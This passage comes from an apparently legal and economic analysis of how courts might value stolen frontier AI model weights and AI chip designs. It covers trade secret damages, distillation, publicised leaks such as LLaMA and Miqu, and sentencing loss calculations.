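| *Epic* (7th Cir. 2020, Wisconsin law) | $140 million | upheld | no |
| *PPG* (3d Cir. 2022, Pennsylvania law) | $8.8 million | upheld | no |
| *Syntel* (2d Cir. 2023) | $285 million | vacated | yes |
| *Motorola* (7th Cir. 2024) | $73.6 million | allowed as part of an alternative total | yes, but use in a rival product is enough |
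| *CSC v. Tata* (5th Cir. 2025) | $56.2 million | upheld | no |

The circuits disagree less than they appear to in the last column. Yoo points out that the *Syntel* court limited its holding to the facts of that case, which were unusual because Syntel never built a competing product. The Seventh Circuit said in a footnote that it agreed with *Syntel*, then found the necessary harm in Hytera's use of the secrets to develop its own radios. On that reasoning, a company that sells access to stolen weights would probably owe avoided costs in any of these circuits.

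The harder case is a lab that runs stolen weights privately, for example to help with its own research, and never sells anything. The secret stays secret and the owner loses no customers. In the Second Circuit, if the lab were caught early, a court might order it to delete the files but award the owner little or no money. Yoo worries that thieves can shape their conduct to exploit *Syntel*, and suggests that courts could respond by awarding royalties, attorney's fees or punitive damages more often. In the Fifth Circuit, the same lab would owe at least what it had saved by the date of the order.

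The Supreme Court has declined to settle the question four times. It declined to hear *Syntel* and *Epic* in late 2023 and *Motorola* in February 2025. Tata Consultancy Services (2026) then asked it to decide whether an owner can recover for unjust enrichment without any harm beyond its actual loss. The Court declined to hear that case on June 15, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist* (2026). These refusals set no precedent, so the answer still depends on where the owner sues.

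None of these decisions binds the federal courts in California, but an AI developer there can cite *Bourns v. Raychem* (2003), which was decided well before the federal statute existed. The Ninth Circuit upheld a $9 million award in that case because development had cost the owner $3 million a year and the theft had saved the defendant at least three years.

A developer that recovers the development costs a thief avoided may have to accept a narrower injunction. In the Tata case, Higginson reasoned that a company that pays the full cost of developing a product should be able to use it. Making Tata pay that cost while banning it from using BaNCS was partly a double penalty, so he kept the money award and ordered the trial judge to narrow the injunction. Tata is still barred from using CSC's secrets themselves.

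Splitting the remedy that way would be hard for weights, because the product and the secret are the same file. A developer would almost certainly want the thief's copy deleted more than it wanted money. A court that followed the Fifth Circuit would then have to limit the award to the benefit the thief got before deletion. If the thief had used the model for three months of a ten-month commercial life, 30 percent of the saving would be a crude but defensible figure.

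### Training an equivalent from scratch

No court has applied avoided cost to frontier model weights, but a court would probably start as in *PPG*, by using what the developer spent as an estimate of what the thief would have spent. For a model like GPT-4.5, that estimate would be roughly $390 million for the final training run alone.

The developer's spending is a weaker proxy for what a thief saves by stealing model weights than it was for airplane windows. A company that starts a year later can read published research that the developer didn't have, and it may be able to rent better chips for the same money. It would also know, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars to find out, that the approach works. These advantages make it less expensive for the company to develop its own model, so it saves less by stealing one.

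Avoided cost partly resolves the argument about whether to count earlier experiments, because a court can include whatever experiments the thief would have had to run. Two companies could therefore steal the same file and save very different amounts. A startup with no experience of large training runs would have needed a great many experiments, while an established lab might have needed only a few.

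A foreign thief might ask for a discount like the one Tata's expert proposed. The discount would be smaller here, because lower wages don't make chips cheaper. If staff account for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, as Cottier and colleagues found for four models, cutting staff costs by 30 to 40 percent lowers the total by 9 to 20 percent.

This reasoning assumes that the thief would otherwise have trained a model. An engineer who copies weights to a personal drive was never going to spend $390 million on a training run, so the theft did not save the engineer that amount. If the engineer takes the weights to a company that then cancels a training run it had budgeted for, the company has saved money, and its canceled chip orders would be excellent evidence of how much.

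### Adapting an open model or buying access

The thief may have had a much cheaper option than developing the same model. Suppose a developer spent $400 million on a model that the thief wanted to use to answer customers' questions about insurance. If the thief could have adapted an open-weight model to do that job equally well for $5 million, the avoided cost is $5 million, not $400 million.

Adapting a model can be very cheap. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on chip time to turn its V3 model into R1, though it knew V3 better than any outsider could.

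The two sides would mainly disagree about what counts as "equivalent". The defense would choose a broad test on which the open model scores nearly as well, while the developer would choose long, difficult tasks on which its own model is clearly ahead. A court should consider what the thief wanted the model for, because that determines which substitutes the thief would have accepted. A thief who planned to compete with the leading developers needed a model as good as theirs. If no open-weight model could be adapted to reach that level, the thief couldn't have obtained an equivalent that way, however much they spent.

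A thief who only wanted to use the model could have paid for access. A company that needs a billion tokens of output a month would pay $40,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million tokens, ignoring the charge for input. Running a stolen copy on two rented servers, if two are enough, would cost about $23,400. The company would save $16,600 a month, or $166,000 over ten months. The cost of servers doesn't cancel out here, because the price of access already covers the developer's servers.

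The equivalent can also come from someone other than the victim. If another developer sells access to a model that is just as good, the price of that access limits what the thief saved, even if the victim would have refused the thief as a customer.

Paid access would not serve someone who wanted to resell the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, because developers seldom sell those rights. Anthropic also restricts access to Claude by region, so a company in a country it doesn't serve would have to buy from someone else or do without.

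### When the saving is time

A thief with enough money may still be unable to train an equivalent model, because it can't lawfully get the chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

A training run of 185 million chip-hours, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, takes about five months on 50,000 chips and more than four years on 5,000. The chip-hour formula gives the same cost for both, but nobody would start a four-year run for a model that competitors will have overtaken long before it ends. If the company can't get enough chips, the lawful route has no meaningful price. Buying smuggled chips wouldn't count as lawful, but renting chips in another country would if the export rules allowed it.

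Multiplying the years saved by the annual cost of development, as in *Bourns*, works when the thief would otherwise have spent those years paying researchers to catch up. But a lab that is short of chips will probably spend its whole research budget anyway, on smaller models, so the theft gets it a better model sooner without reducing its spending.

A court could instead value the head start by the extra profit the thief made, or could expect to make, during the time it gained, but the court would need to decide when that time ended. In *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas*, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Federal Circuit ended a head start when the defendant could have reverse-engineered the product, even if it did so later. For weights, the nearest parallel is the date the thief could lawfully have obtained an equally good model, perhaps because someone published one. If that happened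 ten months after the theft, the thief gained ten months. The court couldn't add the full training cost to the profit, for the reason given in *Motorola*. If the thief wanted the model for its own use and sold nothing, there may be no profits to count.

### Distillation as a substitute

Training on a model's outputs costs far less than developing the model, and developers seem to be doing it on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) explained that labs can rapidly improve their own models this way.

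If each of those exchanges used 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, together they would cost about $700,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's current list price. With ten times as much output per exchange, they would cost about $6.5 million. Either figure is the total for three companies, and is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

The three companies already had capable models and used Claude's answers to improve them, so the few million dollars is the price of an improvement. A defendant could argue that stolen weights save no more than that, but a court would have to add the cost of the model being improved and of the further training. The result would also be an imitation, and nobody would risk stealing the original if imitations were good enough for every purpose.

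It is also doubtful whether distillation of this kind counts as a lawful alternative. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) likewise contrasted the accusation with standard industry practice.

Each side has an argument under trade secret law. The federal statute defines "improper means" to include misrepresentation, and opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. But the definition excludes reverse engineering, and studying a product's answers to build something similar resembles reverse engineering. The developer would also have to identify a secret that the customer obtained, which is difficult when the developer sends the same kind of answers to millions of paying users. Breach of contract is the easier claim, because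 the terms of service generally forbid such training.

In calculating avoided cost, a court may exclude unauthorized distillation as an alternative just because it breaches a contract. The Restatement refers to "legitimate means", and it would be strange to reduce what a thief owes because the thief could have broken a contract instead. The lawful alternatives are distillation with permission, like the arrangement Apple reportedly has with Google for Gemini, and distillation from an open-weight model whose license allows it. Permission from a leading developer may cost a great deal, if the developer will grant it at all. A court that counted unauthorized distillation as an alternative would get a figure in the millions, while one that excluded it might use the cost of a full training run.

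### Gain in place of loss at sentencing

In a criminal case, prosecutors can't simply present the thief's saving as the loss. The judge can use the defendant's gain only after finding that the owner lost money and that the amount can't reasonably be estimated.

The facts of *Syntel* show how much the choice between loss and gain matters. If prosecutors had charged the same conduct as a crime, the judge would have had evidence that TriZetto lost $8.5 million in profits. That is a reasonable estimate of loss, so the judge could not have used Syntel's gain instead. Under the loss table in force since November 1, 2026, a loss of $8.5 million would add 18 offense levels. Using the $285 million in costs that Syntel avoided would add 26, or 28 under the previous table.

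In *PPG*, everyone agreed that the company hadn't shown an actual loss, but a civil court could still award $8.8 million because unjust enrichment depends on the defendant's benefit. A sentencing judge who found no actual or intended loss would have to put the loss at zero. The Fifth Circuit's ruling doesn't help prosecutors either, since it interprets a civil statute that provides for unjust enrichment separately. A sentencing judge must find harm first, which is closer to the approach in *Syntel*.

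That leaves a fairly narrow set of cases. Suppose a thief sells access to stolen weights through resellers for six months while the developer's own sales are growing quickly. Some of the resellers' customers would surely have paid the developer, so the developer lost sales, but the records may not show how many. A judge could try to estimate the number from prices and customer interviews. If the evidence was too poor for an estimate, the judge could use the thief's gain instead.

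The judge would then have to choose between the thief's profit and its avoided cost. Profit is the safer choice. The thief's accounts may show that it made $3 million, but a claim that it avoided $400 million in training costs requires proof that it would otherwise have trained a model. The fraud guideline that the Sentencing Commission replaced in 2001 stated that a defendant's gain would ordinarily underestimate the loss. Avoided cost can easily overestimate it, because a thief can save the cost of an entire research program while taking only a few customers from the owner.

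Under the footnote in *Xue*, a court could also treat the gain a thief hoped for as evidence of intended loss. That inference is weak where the thief hoped to save on research, because a company can plan to save $400 million without intending to cause the developer any loss.

Avoided costs count more clearly toward fines for organizations, because the court sets the maximum fine by tripling a value that includes them. A company that saved $400 million by stealing weights could therefore face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, even if the loss figure at its sentencing was zero.

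## What the owner loses when it keeps its own copy

A thief can save $400 million by copying a file and never cost the developer a single customer. The guideline's alternative to development cost looks at the owner's side of the theft:

reduction in value = what the secret was worth to its owner before the theft − what it is worth afterward

Because the developer can keep selling access to its own copy, the two figures may be nearly identical. According to JD Supra, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be pragmatic and choose any method that is equitable, appropriately punitive and supported by the evidence. When the case involves a copied file, prosecutors following that advice will often choose development cost because it gives a larger figure.

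### Lost sales, lost fees and lower prices

Weights are worth the profit their owner expects from them, and a theft can reduce that profit in a few ways.

Lost profits are the sales the owner would have made without the theft, minus the costs it saved by not making them. If a developer loses $10 million in sales, and serving those customers would have cost $6 million, its lost profit is $4 million. A developer that is short of chips may lose almost nothing, because a customer who leaves frees capacity for another who was waiting.

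A license fee counts as a loss only if someone would have paid it. If a company was negotiating for its own copy of the weights and then bought a stolen one, the developer has lost that fee. An existing licensee might also insist on paying less once a competitor has the same model.

Price erosion is the profit the owner loses on the sales it keeps when competition from the stolen copy forces it to charge less. The owner still has to serve those customers, so the whole price cut comes out of its profit. An expert can't just multiply the cut by current sales, because fewer customers would have bought at the old price. The Federal Circuit required patent owners to account for this in *Crystal Semiconductor v. TriTech* (2001). AI developers also cut prices for reasons unrelated to theft, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2.

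All of these are parts of the reduction in value. A court that has already estimated the fall in expected profit would count the same money twice if it added lost profits for the same months.

### What happens to the copy

Suppose a developer expects a model to earn another $800 million in profit before customers move on to something better. If investigators recover the files before anyone uses them, the reduction in expected profit is zero. An appraiser might object that the thief could have hidden another copy. If there is a 5 percent chance of publication, which would cost the developer $600 million, the expected loss is $30 million. That is a sensible way to price a company, but a sentencing judge would probably reject it because the risk hasn't yet cost the developer anything.

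The owner also still has a trade secret, because one thief's copy doesn't make the information generally known. But the owner has to keep protecting it, for example by cutting off the thief's access and getting a court to order the return or deletion of every copy.

A copy used privately also stays secret, since the user has no reason to share it. The developer's loss depends on whether that user would have been a customer. A foreign intelligence service would not have bought access, so the developer loses no sale, however much the theft harms the public. If a company would otherwise have bought $40,000 of access a month for ten months, the developer loses about $160,000 in profit, which adds 8 offense levels.

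The loss is harder to trace if the company studies the stolen model to improve its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft can endanger a developer's business and erase years of technological advantage. A court can count a lost lead only insofar as it costs the developer money, and the developer may not lose a sale until long after the sentencing.

A rival service causes losses that are easier to see. If the thief sells $30 million of access at half the developer's price, the same use would have cost $60 million at full price. But some of those customers would have gone to another developer or bought nothing. If 40 percent of the use would have gone to the original developer, it lost $24 million in sales and about $9.6 million in profit. Patent courts sometimes use the owner's market share to estimate that percentage, as the Federal Circuit allowed in *State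 Industries v. Mor-Flo* (1989). Market share may overstate the loss here, because a thief who sells at half price also attracts people who would never have paid full price.

If the developer also cut its prices by 5 percent on $500 million of sales to keep its other customers, it lost another $25 million. This loss, called price erosion, can exceed the profit on lost sales. The weights remain secret as long as the rival sells only access to the model.

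Publication is different because the developer can't get the secrecy back. Once the weights are generally known, they stop being a trade secret, so the developer has no trade secret claim against people who download them later. It can still sue the person who published them. The price of access would fall toward the cost of serving the model, as with any open-weight model. The developer would keep some customers who value its support, security and other products. If those customers bring in $200 million of the expected $800 million, the reduction in value is $600 million, or 28 levels.

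In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court said that posting a trade secret on the internet doesn't necessarily destroy it if the posting is obscure or short-lived enough. The size of the weights helps the owner because large files take longer to copy. At 100 megabits a second, a 700-gigabyte model takes almost 16 hours to download, so few home users could get all of it from a link that a host removes within an hour. But a server with a 10-gigabit connection could download it in less than ten minutes.

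### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Leaked weights have reached the public at least twice, and in neither case did the company report a measurable commercial loss.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop. Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people were posting copies or download tools. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially.

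Meta wasn't selling access to LLaMA, so it had no sales to lose. It may even have gained from the leak. In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the one clear winner, because outsiders were now improving its model for free. Measuring the loss by development cost would have given a much higher figure. Meta's paper on LLaMA reports that training the largest version took about 1.02 million chip-hours, or roughly $2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

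The French developer Mistral had more to lose. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, according to VentureBeat. The copy was quantized, meaning it stored each weight less precisely to save space, and it carried a watermark. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's removal.

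The leaked model was old, but in early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, and in some tests it beat the strongest version of Mistral Medium, according to The Decoder. Mistral sold access to Medium and kept its weights private, so some customers could have switched to the free copy. If they did, the effect was too small for anyone to report. Mistral released a better model, Mistral Large, within a month, and by June investors had nearly tripled their valuation of the company.

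These cases suggest that a leak does little damage when the owner gives the model away or is about to replace it. They are much weaker evidence about a current model that brings in billions of dollars a year, but the defense would still cite them in a prosecution over such a model.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No theft or leak of a leading developer's frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. Several incidents since then have come close.

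Fortune (2026) reported that a group got unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, apparently through a contractor's systems. The group could use the model, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they copied the weights.

The following month, hackers asked for no more than $25,000 for five gigabytes of what they said was Mistral's source code, including code for training models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the data didn't come from its core code repositories. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traced the attack to one developer's device and found no impact on the company's infrastructure.

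Fireworks AI runs and customizes models for other companies. In October, hackers accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of its customers, along with parts of datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Fireworks hasn't named the models. Much of its business is in open-weight models, so these may have been customized versions of weights that anyone can download, in which case the only secret is what the customer's own training added.

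The hackers at Fireworks were part of a wave of criminals who steal access to models and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day at some victims and up to $1 million in total. Stolen access is much easier to value than stolen weights because the victim is billed for it. Someone who runs stolen weights pays for the servers, and the developer receives no record of the use.

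### The cost of responding

When investigators recover the files before anyone has used them, the cost of responding may be the only actual loss, and it can be large. If a developer shuts down 50,000 chips for three days to check and rebuild a cluster, then at $2 per chip-hour it has paid $7.2 million for computing it couldn't use, which is enough by itself to add 18 offense levels.

Fireworks' experience illustrates the other costs. The company hired outside investigators, replaced stolen credentials, isolated the affected systems and temporarily shut off some services. Notion, a workplace software company, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and stopped using it to run open-weight models.

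If an employee copies the files, response costs count toward the loss only if they were reasonably foreseeable. Anyone who steals from a large company should expect an investigation, so the cost of finding out what left the network probably qualifies. The guideline excludes the cost of preparing evidence for prosecutors.

When an outsider breaks the computer crime law, losses count whether or not they were foreseeable, and they also include revenue lost because service was interrupted. Fireworks could claim for the services it shut off. Notion's departure is harder to claim for, since a customer that leaves because it no longer trusts the company hasn't left because of an interruption. Employees often escape this broader rule because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who misuse files they are allowed to open don't violate the part of the law that covers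 exceeding authorized access.

The rule for hackers covers the cost of restoring a system to its condition before the offense. Replacing a stolen password does that, but buying a more secure vault for the weights leaves the developer better protected than before. A court should leave out spending on improvements like that, especially if the developer had already planned them.

Restitution covers less. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), Sergio Lagos had used his company to defraud a lender of tens of millions of dollars. The lender spent nearly $5 million on its own investigation and on the company's bankruptcy case, and the trial judge ordered Lagos to repay it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. The statute lists lost income, child care, transportation and "other expenses." The first three are expenses of someone who misses work to help the government, and the Court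 read "other expenses" to mean expenses of the same kind. The Court ruled this way even though the lender had shared its findings with the government.

The Supreme Court left open whether a victim can recover the cost of an investigation that the government asked for, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Rules That Costs of Internal Investigation Are Not Recoverable* (2018). A developer that calls the FBI before investigating and gets the request in writing could argue for recovering that cost. The restitution statute also lets victims recover property or its value, which could cover damaged systems but is hard to apply to weights the owner still has. Much of this may matter little in practice, since the Court noted that over 90 percent of criminal restitution is never collected.

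### What a fall in the share price can show

The guideline also lets judges consider a fall in the value of the victim's shares. An expert would estimate how the shares would have moved without the theft, usually from how the wider market moved, and attribute the rest of the fall to news of the theft.

That works badly for a single secret in a very large company. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its shares typically move 1.5 percent a day, or $15 billion, for reasons specific to the company. An expert could confidently distinguish a fall from the usual noise only if it reached about $30 billion, 40 times the amount needed for the top row of the loss table. A $600 million loss would be 0.06 percent of the company's value. Meta's shares rose about 6 percent on the day the LLaMA link appeared, and nobody would attribute that to the leak.

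Measuring the change in share price over a longer period picks up more unrelated news. For securities fraud, the U.S. Sentencing Commission suggests comparing the average share price during the fraud with the average over the 90 days after the fraud was disclosed. It also tells judges to consider how much of the change came from outside causes. In 90 days, an AI company and its competitors may release several models.

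Share prices are more useful when the victim is small and depends on one product or customer, but even then the cause of a drop can be unclear. AMSC's shares fell 42 percent in a day in April 2011, after it announced that Sinovel, by far its largest customer, was refusing deliveries. AMSC didn't discover the theft of its turbine software until June, so investors were reacting to the lost customer. Prosecutors later argued that Sinovel had stopped buying because it had the stolen software. Sinovel's contracts to buy more than $800 million of products and services were better evidence of the loss than the share price.

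A fall in the share price can also reflect concerns that the law doesn't count as part of the developer's loss. Investors may sell because they now think the developer's security is poor, or because they expect lawsuits and new regulation. An expert would have to separate the part of the fall caused by those concerns from the part caused by expected lost profits. If the developer can prove its lost profits, adding the fall in its share price would count them twice.

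## Valuing a stolen AI chip design

A thief can load stolen model weights onto rented servers within days, but a stolen chip design is useless until a factory makes the chips. A court would choose among the same measures of loss for both, though for a chip design every measure depends on how finished the files were and whether the thief had a realistic way to get the chip made.

### From specification to tape-out

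Chip architects usually start with a simulator that estimates how fast a proposed accelerator would run real AI models. They use it to compare options, such as how much memory to put beside each arithmetic unit, and write their decisions into a specification. A thief who takes the specification learns what the owner chose, and may also learn what the owner rejected if the simulation results are in the same folder. This saves a good team some thinking and keeps it from trying a few designs that wouldn't work.

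Logic designers turn the specification into code. Verification engineers run it through huge numbers of simulated tests, because a mistake is slow and expensive to fix after manufacturing. For a capable competitor, the code is probably the most useful thing to steal, since engineers can read it, change it and adapt it to a different factory. The tests are worth nearly as much, because nobody can safely change the code without them.

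Software turns the code into gates using a library of ready-made cells that the factory supplies for one manufacturing process. Engineers place the gates, wire them together and adjust the result until every signal arrives on time and the layout obeys the factory's rules. Each new process brings more rules, which raises the cost of design, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. The cells and rules tie a finished layout to one factory's process. A thief who wanted to move the chip to another process would need the code, which is hard to recover from the layout.

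Even a chip that has reached tape-out may not work. Intel began preparing its Ice Lake server chip for manufacture in early 2018 and was testing the first samples late that year, but it didn't launch the chip until April 2021, after many revisions, as SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) recounts. A thief who had copied the first layout would have had a faulty design. The engineers' list of known faults could be worth a great deal at that stage.

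A chip layout usually contains more than one company's secrets. OpenAI designed its first accelerator, Jalapeño, while Broadcom handled the chip's implementation and supplied networking technology, according to OpenAI (2026). A layout also contains cells that belong to the factory and any blocks licensed from other companies. A sentencing judge can add up all the victims' losses, but each company can recover only its own. An expert also has to avoid counting a licensed block twice, once as the chip company's expense and again as the licensor's property.

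### What a leading-edge chip costs to design

The consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that designing a fairly large chip for a 2-nanometer process, the current leading edge, costs $725 million. Software accounts for about $314 million of that and verification for $154 million, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The remaining $257 million has to cover the architecture, licensed blocks, physical design, prototypes and testing.

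Shilov also explains why few companies would spend that amount on one chip. IBS assumed a company that owns no earlier designs, builds everything itself and uses no AI design tools. Startups license most of what they need, and large companies reuse blocks they already have.

Other estimates vary by a factor of ten.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|
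| Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication | more than $100 million | one chip, from design to working silicon | 24 |
| Industry experts, to Reuters | up to $500 million | one version of a large AI processor | 28 |
| IBS | $725 million | a 2-nanometer chip with its software, from scratch | 28 |
| Industry experts, to Reuters | up to $1 billion | the same AI processor with its software and supporting hardware | 30 |

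The lowest figure comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below*, which says costs can easily exceed it. Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* repeats the Reuters figures. None of these figures comes from an audited account of a particular chip, so a court should use them to check the owner's records.

Those records would include salaries, design software, license fees, test chips, and masks, which are the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. A full set for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Masks for test versions help engineers find design mistakes, so a court could reasonably count them as a cost of developing the information. Masks for regular production are factory equipment, and a thief who copies a layout doesn't get them.

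OpenAI hasn't published what Jalapeño cost, but it says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who examined the chip for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

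OpenAI's team had 40 engineers when Reuters reported on it. At a guessed $600,000 a year each, they would cost $32 million over 16 months, which adds 20 offense levels. If the whole project cost anything like $500 million, most of the money went to Broadcom, software, test chips and other suppliers, and an expert who looked only at OpenAI's payroll would miss nearly all of the project's cost.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño first results* credits AI with shortening design and verification cycles. If that continues, older designs will have cost their owners much more than a competitor would spend to recreate them. A defendant would then prefer that the court value the design by replacement cost or avoided cost rather than by what the owner originally spent.

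### One chip and the research behind it

Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, up from $12.9 billion the year before and $8.7 billion the year before that, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). That spending covers all of its products, its software and research on future chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in 2024 that developing the Blackwell generation of accelerators had cost roughly $10 billion.

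The $10 billion figure is much closer to what a court needs than the annual totals, but it is still too broad for the theft of one chip's files. A generation of accelerators includes several chips, the hardware that links them and the software that runs on them. Prosecutors could fairly argue that the chip wouldn't exist without the rest of the program. But a thief who copies one layout doesn't learn how the networking software works, so the narrower reading of "that information" seems better here, for the same reason as with weights.

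Reused blocks are harder to value. Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic across customers' chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and accelerator companies carry blocks from one generation to the next. Suppose an arithmetic unit cost $60 million to develop and appears in six chips. A court has good reason to count the full $60 million once, whether the thief takes one of the six designs or all of them, as it would for a base model shared by several products.

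Stock paid to employees can distort the total even more. Nvidia's research costs for the year to January 2026 include $4.7 billion of stock, valued at the share price when Nvidia granted it. Across the whole company, the stock that employees received that year was worth about $5.7 billion when Nvidia granted it and $22.2 billion when they received it. Using the later value would nearly quadruple the stock portion of the cost, even though the amount of design work would be the same.

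### Licensed designs and the Groq deal

Chip designs have an established licensing market, which frontier weights lack. Arm and SiFive license processor designs that other companies build into their own chips. The customer typically pays an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip it sells. Most of the terms are confidential, but AMD announced in 2016 that it would license server processor technology to a joint venture in China for $293 million plus royalties.

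The AMD deal is a useful comparable because the buyer got the right to make chips from someone else's design. But the deal is ten years old and concerns ordinary processors, and AMD owned part of the venture.

If the license set a royalty of, at a guess, 5 percent of a $30,000 selling price, the owner would receive $1,500 a chip, or $30 million for 20,000 chips. But a thief caught before production would owe no royalties, so a court would have to base damages on the upfront fee alone unless it forecast the thief's sales.

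The most relevant recent deal is Nvidia's agreement with Groq, which designs accelerators for answering users' requests quickly. In December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its technology and would hire its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff. Groq kept its cloud business. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia Licenses Groq's Inference Tech, Hires Leadership*, CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, and neither company would comment on the figure.

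Nvidia recorded a price of about $17 billion in its accounts. It paid $13 billion at closing and agreed to pay another $4 billion within a year. Nvidia (2026), its next quarterly report, shows that it still owed nearly all of that $4 billion at the end of April. Nvidia bought none of Groq's existing products, customer contracts or shares.

Nvidia also had to tell its shareholders how much of the price was for technology. It assigned $2.5 billion to Groq's developed technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development. So only about 15 percent of the price was for something a thief could copy. Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI came with no such breakdown.

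Nvidia arrived at the $2.5 billion by estimating what recreating the technology would cost. This is a problem for a court looking for a market price, because an expert who cites the figure as market value is citing a development cost, though one that Nvidia prepared for accounts that outside auditors approved and with no theft case in mind. Nvidia also had a mild incentive to keep the figure low, because a company must write off purchased technology year by year but doesn't have to do that with goodwill.

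The $2.5 billion is still high enough for the maximum 30 levels, and so is a third of it. The full amount presumably covers Groq's whole technology rather than one chip, so a court would have to reduce it to value a single stolen design.

### What a thief could save

A company that wants accelerators can lawfully design its own or buy them. The number it needs determines which option is cheaper, and therefore how much a stolen design would save.

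Suppose a company can buy suitable accelerators for $30,000 each. Nvidia's cost of revenue was 29 percent of its sales, so making such a chip might cost about $9,000. If IBS is right, a company that designs its own chip spends $725 million before making any. A company that steals all the hardware files but none of the software still has to spend $314 million on software, while a company that buys from Nvidia gets the software with the chips.

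| Chips needed | Buy them | Design and make them | Use the stolen design | Saved by stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $300 million | $815 million | $404 million | nothing |
| 20,000 | $600 million | $905 million | $494 million | $106 million |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $411 million |

The company that needs 10,000 chips would lose money by using the stolen files. The largest saving is $411 million, the cost of designing the hardware, excluding the software, and only a company planning to make very many chips would save that much. The example favors the prosecution because it assumes the thief has access to the right factory at a good price and that the design works.

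Access to a factory is the weakest of these assumptions. A factory that can produce 50,000 wafers a month on a 2-nanometer process costs about $28 billion, according to an IBS estimate in SemiMedia's *IBS* (2023), so a thief would have to use someone else's. Very few companies run processes this advanced, and the company whose process the layout was designed for already makes the victim's chips. It might recognize the design, and it has a strong reason not to help steal from a customer.

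A determined buyer can deceive a chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo in 2024 after a chip it had made for Sophgo appeared to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. But a prosecutor would need evidence that a thief planned such a deception before claiming that the thief would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

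A thief limited to an older manufacturing process, as most Chinese companies are under export controls, would have to redo the physical design with larger transistors. The chip might no longer fit on one piece of silicon, in which case the thief would also have to scale down the architecture or split it across several pieces. The specification and code would still save work, but the layout, though the most finished of the files, would save almost none.

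Software can matter just as much. Nvidia's libraries make its chips practical to use, as Nvidia (2025) told shareholders. A thief who copied the hardware of a less widely used accelerator would have to write a compiler and persuade customers to adapt their programs. If few customers did, the chips would be hard to sell even at a low price.

Some thieves could also have learned part of the design lawfully by buying a finished chip and photographing it layer by layer. A court would then have to subtract the value of what they could have learned that way. This method isn't possible for chips that the owner never sells. Copying the layout would still be unlawful, because a federal statute from 1984 protects it separately.

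### Valuing part of a design

Thieves often take only part of a chip design, since few employees have access to all of it. In the Google case, for example, the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists architecture and software specifications for TPU versions 4 and 6 but no layouts.

A court could count the cost up to the stage the thief reached. If the hardware for a chip cost $411 million, that cost might be divided among the stages like this (the split is invented).

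| Most advanced files taken | Cost up to that stage | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| specification | $30 million | 20 |
| logic code and tests | $250 million | 26 |
| layout | $411 million | 28 |

This works because each stage builds on the last. A layout reflects the architects' decisions even if the thief never sees the specification. A specification contains none of the later work, so it would be a mistake to charge a thief who took only that document with the cost of the whole chip, or of two whole chips in Google's case.

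The method is less convincing at the top of the table. A thief with only the layout could manufacture the chip but would struggle to alter it, while a thief with the code could alter the design but would struggle to manufacture it. The defense would argue that $411 million overstates the value of a file that only one factory can use. As with an unfinished model, that argument is about value and shouldn't change a figure based on cost.

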